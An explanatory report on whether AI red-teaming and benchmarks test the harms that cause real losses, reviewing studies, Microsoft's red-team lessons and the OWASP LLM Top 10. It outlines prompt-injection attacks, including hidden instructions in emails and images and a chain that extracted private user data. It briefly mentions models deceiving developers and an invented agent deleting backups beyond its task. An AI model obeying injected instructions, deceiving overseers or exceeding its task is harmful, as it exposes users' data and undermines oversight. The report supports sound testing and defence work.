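# Whether AI red-teaming measures the harms that actually cause losses

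## What red-teaming is and what counts as a loss

AI red-teaming is a structured attempt to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that its developers can find the failures and fix them. Developers do this before they release a model and often afterwards, and governments have written the practice into policy. Critics complain that much of this work finds failures that are easy to see but do little damage, and overlooks those that cause financial loss, illness, injury or death.

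Two invented examples show how some failures are easier to test for than others. In the first, a retailer's chatbot replies to a customer with a racial slur. The customer posts a screenshot, the retailer apologises, and public attention fades within a week. In the second, a company asks a software agent, an AI system that can run commands and use other programs as well as write text, to delete old test files. It also deletes the customer records and their backups, and the company cannot bill its customers for a month. A tester can provoke the slur from a chat window in an afternoon and recognise it immediately. To provoke the deletion, the tester needs a copy of the company's systems, the agent's real permissions, and realistic data whose loss would matter. A tester with little time will probably find the slur and miss the deletion, though this doesn't settle which failure matters more.

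### From war games to chatbots

Red-teaming is older than computers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the colour to the Soviet Union instead. It also mentions a much earlier relative, the Devil's Advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed from the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood.

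Computer security adopted red-teaming in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified systems as an enemy would. After 2001, red teams also tested physical security and tried to trick staff, for instance with fraudulent emails. They looked for the worst case. Gillespie and colleagues write that typical scenarios were the theft of sensitive information and attacks on infrastructure, and that the aim was to prevent financial and operational disaster.

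With generative AI, red-teaming still often concerns the security of the model, according to the same essay, but it increasingly means provoking the model into hateful, pornographic or biased replies before a user does. Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red teams now concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect what happens when models, users and surrounding software interact. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) similarly argues that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of computer-security red-teaming, and that its practitioners should also test the parts of a system that contain no AI. The invented deletion fits that argument, since the agent's mistake was ruinous only because somebody had given it write access to the backups. However, these works argue for a change of practice, and Gillespie and colleagues describe theirs as observations rather than an empirical study, so establishing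 how much testing goes to offensive text requires a count.

Official definitions have not made the term "red-teaming" much more precise. A US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, described AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", with examples ranging from discriminatory outputs to misuse. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) objects that this definition leaves open which failures to look for, who should look, and what should happen to the findings. It warns that treating red-teaming as an answer to every possible risk verges on "security theater", a display of safety with little substance.

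### Red teams, evaluations and system cards

An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test that scores an AI system on an ability or a behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any systematic assessment of a system, and reserves "benchmark" for a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks. Fixed tasks make it possible to compare two models, or the same model at different times. Red-team results are somewhat harder to compare, because the team changes its approach as it sees how the system responds, but this also means it can find failures that nobody had thought to test for.

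The distinction between red-teaming and evaluation has become less clear as software has taken over much of the attacking. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated. Automated attacks can yield an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader judges to have produced the forbidden result, which is much like an evaluation score.

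People still do some of the red-teaming. Developers use their own employees and bring in outsiders. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts on GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, most of them from cybersecurity or from trust and safety (the policing of online platforms). Anthropic enlisted several hundred crowdworkers for an early model and told them to "make the AI behave badly". More than 2,000 volunteers attacked leading models at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. Deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work or products, can hire one of the small security firms that now specialise in AI. Governments also take part, including the United Kingdom through its AI Security Institute.

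The harms that a red-teaming exercise finds depend partly on who attacks the system and what instructions they receive. In the six exercises that the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues examined, crowds with little time tended to seek harmful outputs that were easy to get, which could leave more complex risks untested. Subject experts had more freedom and explored different risks in more detail. The 2026 review concludes that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery", because the wording of the task limits the harms that an exercise can find.

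Most exercises also stop once harmful content appears, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out, and testers rarely check what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search. The exercises therefore don't measure uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available. They show that a model wrote a dangerous paragraph, but not whether anyone could do damage with it.

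Outsiders learn about this testing mainly from the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report the tests done and the risks found. Organisers published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they had found in only three of the six exercises. A clean report does not prove that a model is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls red-teaming a pillar of modern risk assessment but acknowledges that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities and that systems of several interacting agents are particularly hard to test.

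### Harms, incidents and hazards

In all these definitions, harm covers damage to people's bodies, minds, money and rights, and to organisations, communities and the environment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes actual harm from potential harm. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which includes near misses.

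The agent's delete command counts as a hazard if an engineer cancels it in time and as an incident if nobody does. The slur can also qualify as an incident, because Perset and Aranda place hate speech under violations of rights. A count of incidents would give the deletion and the slur the same weight. The OECD's definition of a "serious" incident covers deaths, serious harm to health and damage of similar gravity, but each jurisdiction decides what is serious. The OECD also allows that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one, so a thousand slurs may deserve a different judgement from one.

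*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared definitions of an AI incident and found no agreement on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public list maintained by a nonprofit, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event". The European Union's AI Act defines serious incidents by harm that has occurred. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer and raises the risk of catastrophe before anyone has been harmed. These definitions loosely share the idea that an incident is an event in which somebody alleges that an AI system contributed to harm, and a single report may describe a large loss or none.

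*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, instead distinguishes tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm, such as death, injury, financial loss or damaged property, is material, so a third party can observe and verify it. Intangible harm, such as discrimination, hate speech or psychological harm, generally can't be observed directly, although its consequences may be visible. CSET drew this distinction because its annotators, working through about 100 incidents, agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one difficult case, from October 2020, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, others a source of real distress to the fans or the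 referee.

CSET also requires that the harm would not have occurred without the AI system's behaviour. The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in 2018 meets this test, because the car's software struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians. The test excludes a 2017 crash in Delhi, where a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check.

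Material loss is narrower than harm and close to what CSET calls tangible harm. It means death, injury, money lost, property or data destroyed, or a legal payment, not offence or embarrassment. The slur by itself causes offence, but if the customer sues and wins, the retailer also has a material loss. Tangible and intangible harm often occur together. The Dutch tax authority, using a system to predict fraud, wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits. Families lost their payments and fell into debt, which is tangible harm. The system also treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, so the authority accused immigrant families disproportionately, which Hoffmann and Frase class as intangible harm.

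This way of sorting harms reflects how easily an outsider can verify them, not how much they matter. A death is a loss whether or not anyone puts a price on it. Discrimination can deprive someone of a job, a home or simply equal treatment, and that is a loss even if no court ever sets an amount. Harm can also occur without leaving a financial record. For example, an applicant rejected by a screening program may never learn why, and so never complain. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists treating missing data as an absence of harm among the main problems with incident counts. It adds that databases built from news reports tend to over-represent sudden, dramatic events and under-represent slow, diffuse ones.

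Severity is how bad a failure is if it happens, regardless of how often it happens. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, for example, uses a language model to rate each entry in the AI Incident Database on 13 categories of harm, at five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. The lowest level includes incidents with no reported harm in that category, so "Negligible" may mean that the harm was small or that none was reported.

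### Expected loss

Perset and Aranda describe risk as a function of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. The simplest such function multiplies the two. For a system that can fail in *n* different ways, the expected loss per year is

**L = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₙcₙ**

where *f* is the number of times a year that a given failure happens and *c* is its average cost when it does. Suppose a company runs both a chatbot and a software agent, with these invented figures:

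| Failure | Times a year | Average cost | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives an offensive reply | 2,000 | $10 | $20,000 |
| Chatbot misstates the refund policy | 60 | $500 | $30,000 |
| Agent deletes customer records | 0.05 (once in 20 years) | $4,000,000 | $200,000 |

The total expected loss is $250,000. Offensive replies make up 97 per cent of the failures but 8 per cent of the expected loss. The deletion makes up 80 per cent of the expected loss, though it would not appear in most years' accounts.

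The result depends heavily on how often the deletion happens, which is the hardest figure to know. If it happened once in 400 years instead of once in 20, its expected loss would be $10,000, half that of the offensive replies. The company would be slow to learn from experience which rate is right. Even at a 5 per cent chance each year, it would go a decade without a deletion about 60 per cent of the time.

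Mengesha and colleagues split frequency into exposure, meaning how much opportunity there is for a harm to occur, and the rate of harm per unit of exposure. If a chatbot's user base grows tenfold and its rate of harm stays the same, it will produce roughly ten times as many failures. The number of entries in a database is a poor measure of either quantity. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them, and found two matching records for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that those twelve records covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some of the records summarised many conversations.

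The cost term also depends on whose losses are counted and in what unit. A total from a company's own accounts omits its customers' losses, and any total in dollars omits deaths and discrimination unless someone assigns them a price. An analyst can repeat the calculation for lives lost, or for people wrongly refused a benefit, and keep the totals separate.

### Coverage, ranking and prediction

The charge that red-teaming measures the wrong harms bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them may leave the others untouched.

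Coverage is whether testers try to produce the failures that cause losses. At the invented company, this would mean giving the agent a realistic copy of the database and trying to make it delete the records. Readers can check coverage in test sets, red-team instructions and system cards, at least for the testing that organisations disclose.

Ranking concerns whether the people who write risk lists and safety policies rate the costly failures as the most serious. A developer could test for deletion every week and still rate it as less serious than offensive speech. Ranking failures by severity can correctly produce a different order from ranking them by expected loss. A rare catastrophe belongs at the top of a list ordered by severity, even if its frequency is so low or uncertain that its expected loss is small or unknown.

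Prediction concerns whether a system with a worse test score goes on to cause more loss. Testers might choose the right failure and rate it correctly, but test for it in a setting so unlike ordinary use that the score has little to do with how often the failure happens in practice. Bengio and colleagues say that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk, and call this an "evaluation gap". Good testing also makes the relationship harder to detect, because when a developer finds a flaw and fixes it before release, a bad score is followed by a small loss. A weak correlation between scores and losses could therefore mean either that the tests were useless or that they worked.

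## What red teams and benchmarks spend their effort on

No public source appears to give the hours or money that developers spend testing for each type of harm. In the six exercises examined in Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey, organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts, and none gave a full cost. The available figures are therefore all proxies for effort, such as counts of attacks, research papers or test questions. These counts can mislead because a thousand automated requests for insults can cost less than having one specialist attack a company's database for a day.

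### Two early exercises

In the best-documented early exercise, Anthropic told crowdworkers to get its models "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of 38,961 attacks by 324 people in the United States. Workers chose their own topics, exchanged a few messages with the assistant, and rated their success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately let them decide what "harmful" meant. About 50 people produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, so the dataset mostly shows what a small group thought of trying.

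The harmful replies ranged from offensive language to subtler kinds of unethical content. In a short memo on the same research, Anthropic labelled clusters of similar attacks, including profanity, violence, adult content, assault and misinformation. Some of these go beyond offensive text, since misinformation can cost people money and advice on assault can get someone hurt. But the models could only converse, so no worker could have provoked anything like the hypothetical deletion of customer records. The researchers also tried asking workers how harmful and how actionable the replies were, which comes closer to asking whether anyone could do damage with them. They saw no clear signal in the answers and left them out of the results.

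The 2023 DEF CON exercise drew more people but gave each of them little time. Gillespie and colleagues report that the organisers lowered technical barriers so that novices, even children, could take part alongside security consultants and doctoral students. According to Feffer and colleagues, each attendee could complete only one task, and tasks in crowd exercises took about 30 to 50 minutes. Both exercises are good evidence of what members of the public can provoke in a short chat, but they are much weaker evidence of how developers divide their whole effort. In two of the six cases in the 2024 survey, red-teaming lasted six or seven months before release.

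### What researchers publish

For the same survey, Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk they studied. They called a risk "dissentive" if people may disagree about its definition or its danger, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if people agree that a working system should never produce the result, as with leaks of private information or code with security holes. Sixty-nine papers (66 per cent) studied only dissentive risks, 19 (18 per cent) studied only consentive ones, 14 covered both and two covered neither. They concluded that researchers were putting too much effort into behaviour that may be acceptable in some contexts.

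That finding supports the critics only loosely, because the categories sort failures by whether people agree they are bad, not by how much harm they do. Instructions for building a bomb are dissentive, since some people would accept them in some contexts, yet a reply that actually helped someone build one could lead to deaths. A leak of harmless training data is consentive but may cause no loss. The 66 per cent is therefore not the share of research that goes to failures causing little loss.

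A more recent review, *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), covers 76 papers on red-teaming language models, found by searching major conferences and digital libraries in June 2025. Sixty-six of the papers (87 per cent) reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition. Fifty-three (70 per cent) reused an existing list of risks. The most reused dataset was AdvBench, a 2023 collection of 520 harmful requests.

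Wan and colleagues then gave identical replies from two models to eight automatic graders that the reviewed papers had used. For one type of attack, a single human annotator counted 4.2 per cent of attempts as successful against one model and 5.0 per cent against the other. The graders' figures ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, and two graders disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. The results differ partly because some graders count any reply that isn't a refusal, while others look for text that could plausibly do harm. In one example, a model asked for fake news wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, which the simplest grader would count as a successful attack. The human annotator was also lenient on requests about weapons or hacking, counting a reply that supplied steps even if the steps would not work. A high attack success rate can therefore include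 many replies that nobody could use.

### What practitioners describe

Two interview studies describe how testers choose their targets. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-team datasets. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. Nineteen worked on single-turn attacks, in which the tester sends one message and grades one reply. Ten reused existing datasets and often adopted those datasets' definitions of harm.

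These testers did think about severity. One had filled a dataset mainly with requests for illegal advice, calling this "most important and most straightforward", and considered fake news about celebrities less severe. It is hard to tell whether importance or convenience influenced that choice more. Another said that successful attacks "aren't always as harmful as they seem", because a model may answer a request for bomb instructions with fiction. None of the 22 had worked with specialists from outside computer science on red-teaming, so they had limited ability to tell a usable answer from a useless one in fields such as chemistry.

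Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also write that red-teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, fit regulatory requirements or have caused public controversy. This may be the clearest statement of the critics' complaint, but it comes from their review of earlier literature, not their interviews, and they did not count anything to support it. They also excluded projects on security exploits and code generation when recruiting, so their interviews were unlikely to reveal much testing for data theft or sabotage.

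Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. They excluded two people who tested AI systems in textile manufacturing because that work concerned substandard cloth, which is a material loss, and not the effect of AI-generated content on users.

Some of the accounts fit the complaint well. One interviewee, an outside expert who tested a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and internet-monitoring firms. The expert's job was to write prompts and see whether the chatbot repeated any of the terms. At a social media company, a team of four divided up a similar list and discussed nothing beyond it.

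Other interviewees had looked for more damaging failures and found them. A red team testing weather-prediction software got into its back end and paused the sensors that fed the AI system. The team had earlier generated fake disaster warnings with some entertaining touches, and managers had liked them enough to consider promoting them on social media. When the managers realised that the team could force its way into the system and that the defenders had no remedy, they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The testers had found a serious failure that the organisation did not want to hear about, and a count of test topics would not show that reaction.

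### Microsoft's hundred products

Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of red teaming from inside a large company. It describes more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. In 2021 the team focused on application security. Since then it has increasingly tested for harmful content, the shift critics describe, but it has also kept testing for stolen data, leaked passwords and attackers running their own code on a company's machines.

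Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start from possible real-world damage and work backwards to the attacks that might cause it. They argue that this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a favourite method of attack. The same language model could help a novelist or summarise patients' medical records. The second use is far riskier, but a tester who examines only the model would get the same results for both.

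In one operation, the team used prompts in less common languages to discover the names of a product's internal functions. It then used prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads) to make the system write a script that called those functions. Running the script extracted private user data. The testers wrote the prompts by hand and needed no advanced mathematics, but they needed access to the whole product.

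In one of the paper's five case studies, testers put forbidden instructions inside an image to get a model to produce illegal content. In another, they checked whether an image generator drew bosses as men and secretaries as women. A third looked at how a chatbot answered people in distress, where bad replies could affect someone's health. The other two involve problems that could lead more directly to the loss of money or data. Testers connected a language model to speech software and showed that it could run a scam by voice. They also found that a video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, through which an attacker could reach internal systems. Questioning the AI model would not have revealed this fault, because it was in FFmpeg. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate their advice, so they show what one well-resourced team can test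 but not how it usually spends its time.

### Benchmark questions by type of risk

Microsoft's red team leaves safety benchmarks to other teams. But developers publish benchmark scores in their technical reports, and the questions are easy to count. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) classified 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, using categories from the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. The code lists abilities and tendencies that developers of the most powerful models should assess. The researchers used a language model to classify the questions, after checking it against expert labels for 597 questions and finding substantial agreement. Some of the categories appear below. A question can fall into several categories, so the shares for the full set add up to more than 100 per cent.

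| What the question tests | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up ("hallucination") | 104,640 | 53.7% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 18.6% |
| Tendency to use abilities harmfully | 1,857 | 1.0% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.3% |
| Use of tools, including computers | 191 | 0.1% |
| Attacks on computer systems | 31 | 0.02% |
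| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 | 0.01% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.003% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |

The largest category is factual error, not offensive text. Factual errors can be expensive, as when the hypothetical chatbot hallucinated a refund policy. But the classification counts any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, and about 83 per cent of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Not knowing a historical date doesn't show that a model will invent a refund policy. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the benchmarks don't test for hallucination in long conversations or in medical and legal advice.

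The figures in the upper rows of the table also depend heavily on the weight given to each of the six benchmarks. Bias accounts for 29 per cent of all questions. Counting each benchmark equally, as in the averages that Prandi and colleagues emphasise, lowers its share to 17 per cent and raises that of hallucination to 62 per cent. Leaving out MMLU, which supplies 59 per cent of the questions, raises bias to roughly 69 per cent, because most of the remaining questions come from BBQ, a benchmark built to detect social stereotypes. The lower rows hardly change under any of these methods. Outside MMLU, the classifier found two questions about attacks on computer systems and one about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

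Prandi and colleagues also group the categories into broad risks. They report that 88.2 per cent of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, 0.8 per cent on cyber-attacks and 0.4 per cent on loss of control over AI systems. The 88.2 per cent is not very informative, because it includes every question about hallucination or bias. Only the 642 questions in the table concern manipulation directly.

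### Testing that these counts miss

A zero in the table means that none of these six benchmarks has questions on the subject, though other tests may cover it. Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that developers commonly report, plus one newer set of expert questions, and left out those that measure only coding or mathematics. Their survey of developers' documents also lists tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which are not among the six. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported using them. The researchers also mention specialised and often confidential evaluations by outside groups such as METR and Apollo.

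The other studies probably also overstate how much of AI testing concerns harmful text. The two sets of interviews excluded security exploits and industrial faults, and Wan and colleagues warn that their review may miss industry reports and papers that avoid the word "red-teaming". These gaps don't account for the pattern in published research, which clearly reuses old lists of harm.

The evidence also predates the wide spread of software agents that can act on their own. Microsoft's account stops in October 2024, and Wan and colleagues ran their search in June 2025. Wan and colleagues do cite AgentHarm, a 2025 benchmark for harmful behaviour by agents, and developers' current system cards report tests of agents and of cyber-attack skills. None of these studies measures how much such testing has grown since 2025, so the growth weakens the critics' case by an unknown amount.

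### Why visible failures attract testing

Dataset reuse is the best-supported explanation for the pattern. It appears in both the review of 76 papers and the interviews with dataset builders. One interviewee chose a dataset that earlier papers had used so that the results could be compared fairly, and others had few datasets to choose from. Reuse can also inflate the counts, since two interviewees complained that AdvBench and BeaverTails, another popular dataset, contain many requests for the same harmful act in different words. An early choice of harms can therefore persist for years without anyone reconsidering whether those harms matter most.

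There is also good evidence that ease of grading influences which harms researchers test, though the relationship is less simple than critics suggest. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can reliably tell whether a reply contains hate speech or explicit sexual content, but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, where the team needed human specialists. One of the dataset builders had run a competition that produced more than two million conversations, far too many for people to read. Only 13 of the 76 papers in the review used human annotators. Researchers who need to grade thousands of replies therefore have a reason to prefer harms that software can recognise.

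Yet Bullwinkel and colleagues also call harmful content harder to measure than security flaws. Testers can usually reproduce a security flaw, explain it and say how serious it is. With harmful content, they may not know how often a prompt will work, why it works, or how much the result matters. The two observations are compatible because software can spot a slur with little effort, but nobody can easily say how much harm the slur does. An expert may need days to find a route into a database, but will then have little doubt about its importance. Easy grading would push testers towards looking for slurs, but no study has compared the effort needed to test for different harms, so the size of this effect is unknown.

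Access probably matters as much as grading. Many of the testers whom Majumdar and colleagues criticise for concentrating on the model have little choice. Crowdworkers and conference volunteers, and often academic researchers, can only send a model prompts and read its replies, so they cannot test for something like the invented deletion. One of the dataset builders lost access to OpenAI's models after the company flagged the harmful content that the research required. Microsoft's team, which works inside the company, could attack whole products, and it found a flaw in a video-processing service as well as weaknesses in models. This suggests that access shapes what testers find, although Microsoft also has more money and staff than a university laboratory.

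There is direct but limited evidence that regulators, clients and managers influence red-teaming. Two of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed worked from lists of banned words. Another, an engineer at an online retailer, said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, since regulators would go after the worst. Eleven interviewees said that red-teaming began only after the software had been built, when a deep flaw is expensive to fix and managers have most reason to hope that nobody finds one. One interviewee recalled a boss hinting, on the fifth day of testing, that the defenders should win. The interviewees were a small group in one country, and lists of politically sensitive words are unlikely to have the same influence everywhere.

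Press attention is the most familiar explanation for which harms red teams test, but it has the least evidence behind it. Gillespie and colleagues write that user complaints and critical press coverage have driven AI red-teaming, as they earlier drove social media companies to hire moderators. They point out that the two fields focus on strikingly similar harms, including hate speech, graphic violence, sexual content and self-harm. This resemblance could also arise because companies gave red-teaming work to people who had moderated social media, regardless of press coverage. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare when news stories appeared with when developers added each harm to their tests, but developers rarely publish when they added them.

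## How OWASP and NIST classify and rank harms

Testers who reuse a published list of risks also adopt its priorities, and 70 per cent of the papers in Wan and colleagues' review reused one. Companies that build products on language models often use lists from OWASP and NIST. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation whose members write free guidance on software security. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US government agency that publishes technical standards and voluntary guidance on AI.

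OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, its best-known document on AI, ranks security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, security teams use it to test AI systems, choose safeguards and document risks for auditors and boards. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 edition in the 48 hours after its release in August.

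### The 2026 list

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Something the model reads changes its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The system reveals private or confidential data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The system has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A model, library or other outside component is faulty or malicious |
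| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone corrupts the training data or the model |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use runs up huge bills or blocks the service |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The model produces false output credible enough for a person or program to act on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | The system reveals instructions or other background material meant to stay hidden |
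| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The searchable store from which the system retrieves documents has flaws |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

Offensive text has no entry of its own in the OWASP list. The closest entry is prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP includes biased or otherwise harmful content among its possible effects. Of the invented failures, the deleted customer records fall under excessive agency and the misstated refund policy under misinformation, while the slur would be covered only if an injected prompt had caused it. This is weak evidence against the complaint that the industry's risk lists put offensive speech first. OWASP set out to rank security risks, so the absence of hate speech reflects the list's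 scope and doesn't show how serious OWASP's members think hate speech is.

The ten entries are also different kinds of thing. Prompt injection is a way into a system, disclosure of sensitive information is a result, and excessive agency is a condition that makes many other failures worse. Suppose an email contains hidden instructions, and an AI office assistant with access to every file obeys them and sends the payroll to a stranger. That event involves all three risks, and a company would learn little about its cost from their ranks.

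Unbounded consumption, the entry most directly about money, climbed furthest, rising four places from last on the list a year earlier. OWASP used to treat it mainly as an attack that makes a service unavailable, and now stresses that an attacker can cheaply trigger very expensive computation. Eilon Cohen of the security firm Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, which sells software-security tools, that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, and that an agent stuck in a loop can exhaust a budget without an attacker.

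Excessive agency rose three places. Jeremy London of Keeper Security attributes the rise to companies moving from simple chat interfaces to agents with memory, file access and permission to carry out multi-step tasks. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the ranking. He argues that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security holes, so restricting it could make it less secure. That might be true for some repair work, but it doesn't justify giving an agent write access to backups when its task is to tidy up test files.

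Improper output handling fell from fifth to last on OWASP's list of ten. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's detailed account of the new edition, attributes the fall to the growing urgency of the other risks and notes that OWASP widened this entry. Because the ranking is relative, a risk can drop even if its danger stays the same or grows.

### Practitioners' votes and incident records

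OWASP based earlier editions on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, it also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Using automatic classifiers, it found that 6,639 of the records, or 86 per cent, were detailed enough to sort. It then gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the records one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of people, but they wanted to ensure that a wide gap between the vote and the records could change an entry's rank.

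Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency ranked similarly in the vote and in the records. The rankings differed most for prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have fallen outside the top ten on the records alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the records, a difference Invicti describes as the widest on the list.

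A weighted average of ranks could hardly have kept prompt injection in first place. It ranked first in the vote but 11th or lower in the records, so its average would be at least 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, if it was second on both measures, would average 2 and take the top position. OWASP may have combined scores instead of ranks, with prompt injection far ahead in the vote, or it may have left some room for judgement. Either way, prompt injection's first place reflects practitioners' beliefs far more than the records.

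OWASP attributes the low count to good defenses, arguing that teams work hard against prompt injection, "so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This could be true, since a danger that people have controlled produces few recorded incidents. But the same argument could be used to explain a low count for any risk that practitioners fear. To support it, OWASP would need to measure attempted attacks, or compare companies that defend against injection with companies that don't.

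Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is now widely considered unavoidable and that attackers are improving faster than models are at detecting them. This makes the simplest form of the explanation harder to accept. If he is right, the successful defences are probably outside the models. They may be in the surrounding software, where narrow permissions limit the damage a manipulated model can do. Constantin (2026), in an article for the technology news site The Next Web, reports that Wilson recommends such limits, with tools that can only read data and human approval for anything hard to reverse. Constantin also points out that Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company. Many others who have commented on the list also sell security products, so they have some interest in the risks appearing urgent.

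At least two other things could explain the low count. Vulnerability databases usually list flaws in particular products, often ones the vendor can fix. Prompt injection works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a vendor may see no separate flaw to report. The classifiers might also have filed some injections under their consequences. If an injected instruction made an assistant leak medical records, a classifier could reasonably call the event a disclosure of sensitive information.

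Another OWASP publication from 2026 gives prompt injection a much larger role. It reviews the security of AI agents using vulnerability records, vendors' warnings and breach reports. Help Net Security summarised its finding in the headline *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). The two results are compatible if injection matters more for agents than for other applications, or if the agent report sorted failures by cause. They show that where prompt injection ranks in incident data depends heavily on which incidents someone collects and how they sort them.

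Invicti suggests that practitioners still picture misinformation as a person reading a wrong answer in a chat window, when the answer may now go straight into another program. In its example, a coding assistant reports a critical security hole that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it, which costs the company three hours' pay. Repeated across a large company, such errors could cost more than a rare break-in, but counting records cannot show whether they do.

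The high count may also partly reflect OWASP's choice of sources. A false answer isn't normally a security flaw, so few vulnerability databases would list one, while a database of AI harms would list many. The more records OWASP took from AI harm databases, the higher misinformation would rank. Practitioners' low votes may partly reflect their jobs, because a security team is seldom responsible for whether a chatbot gets the refund policy right. Prandi and colleagues found that benchmark developers give factual error more attention than anything else, although they test for it mostly with exam questions.

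### What vulnerability records can show about loss

The incident data is weaker evidence of harm than Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, suggests. Patel describes the vote as a record of what practitioners worry about and the incident data as a record of what has caused real harm. But a vulnerability record usually shows only that somebody found a flaw in a product. The main public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each flaw a number whether or not anyone has exploited it, so it can include a flaw that a researcher found and the vendor fixed before anyone lost anything.

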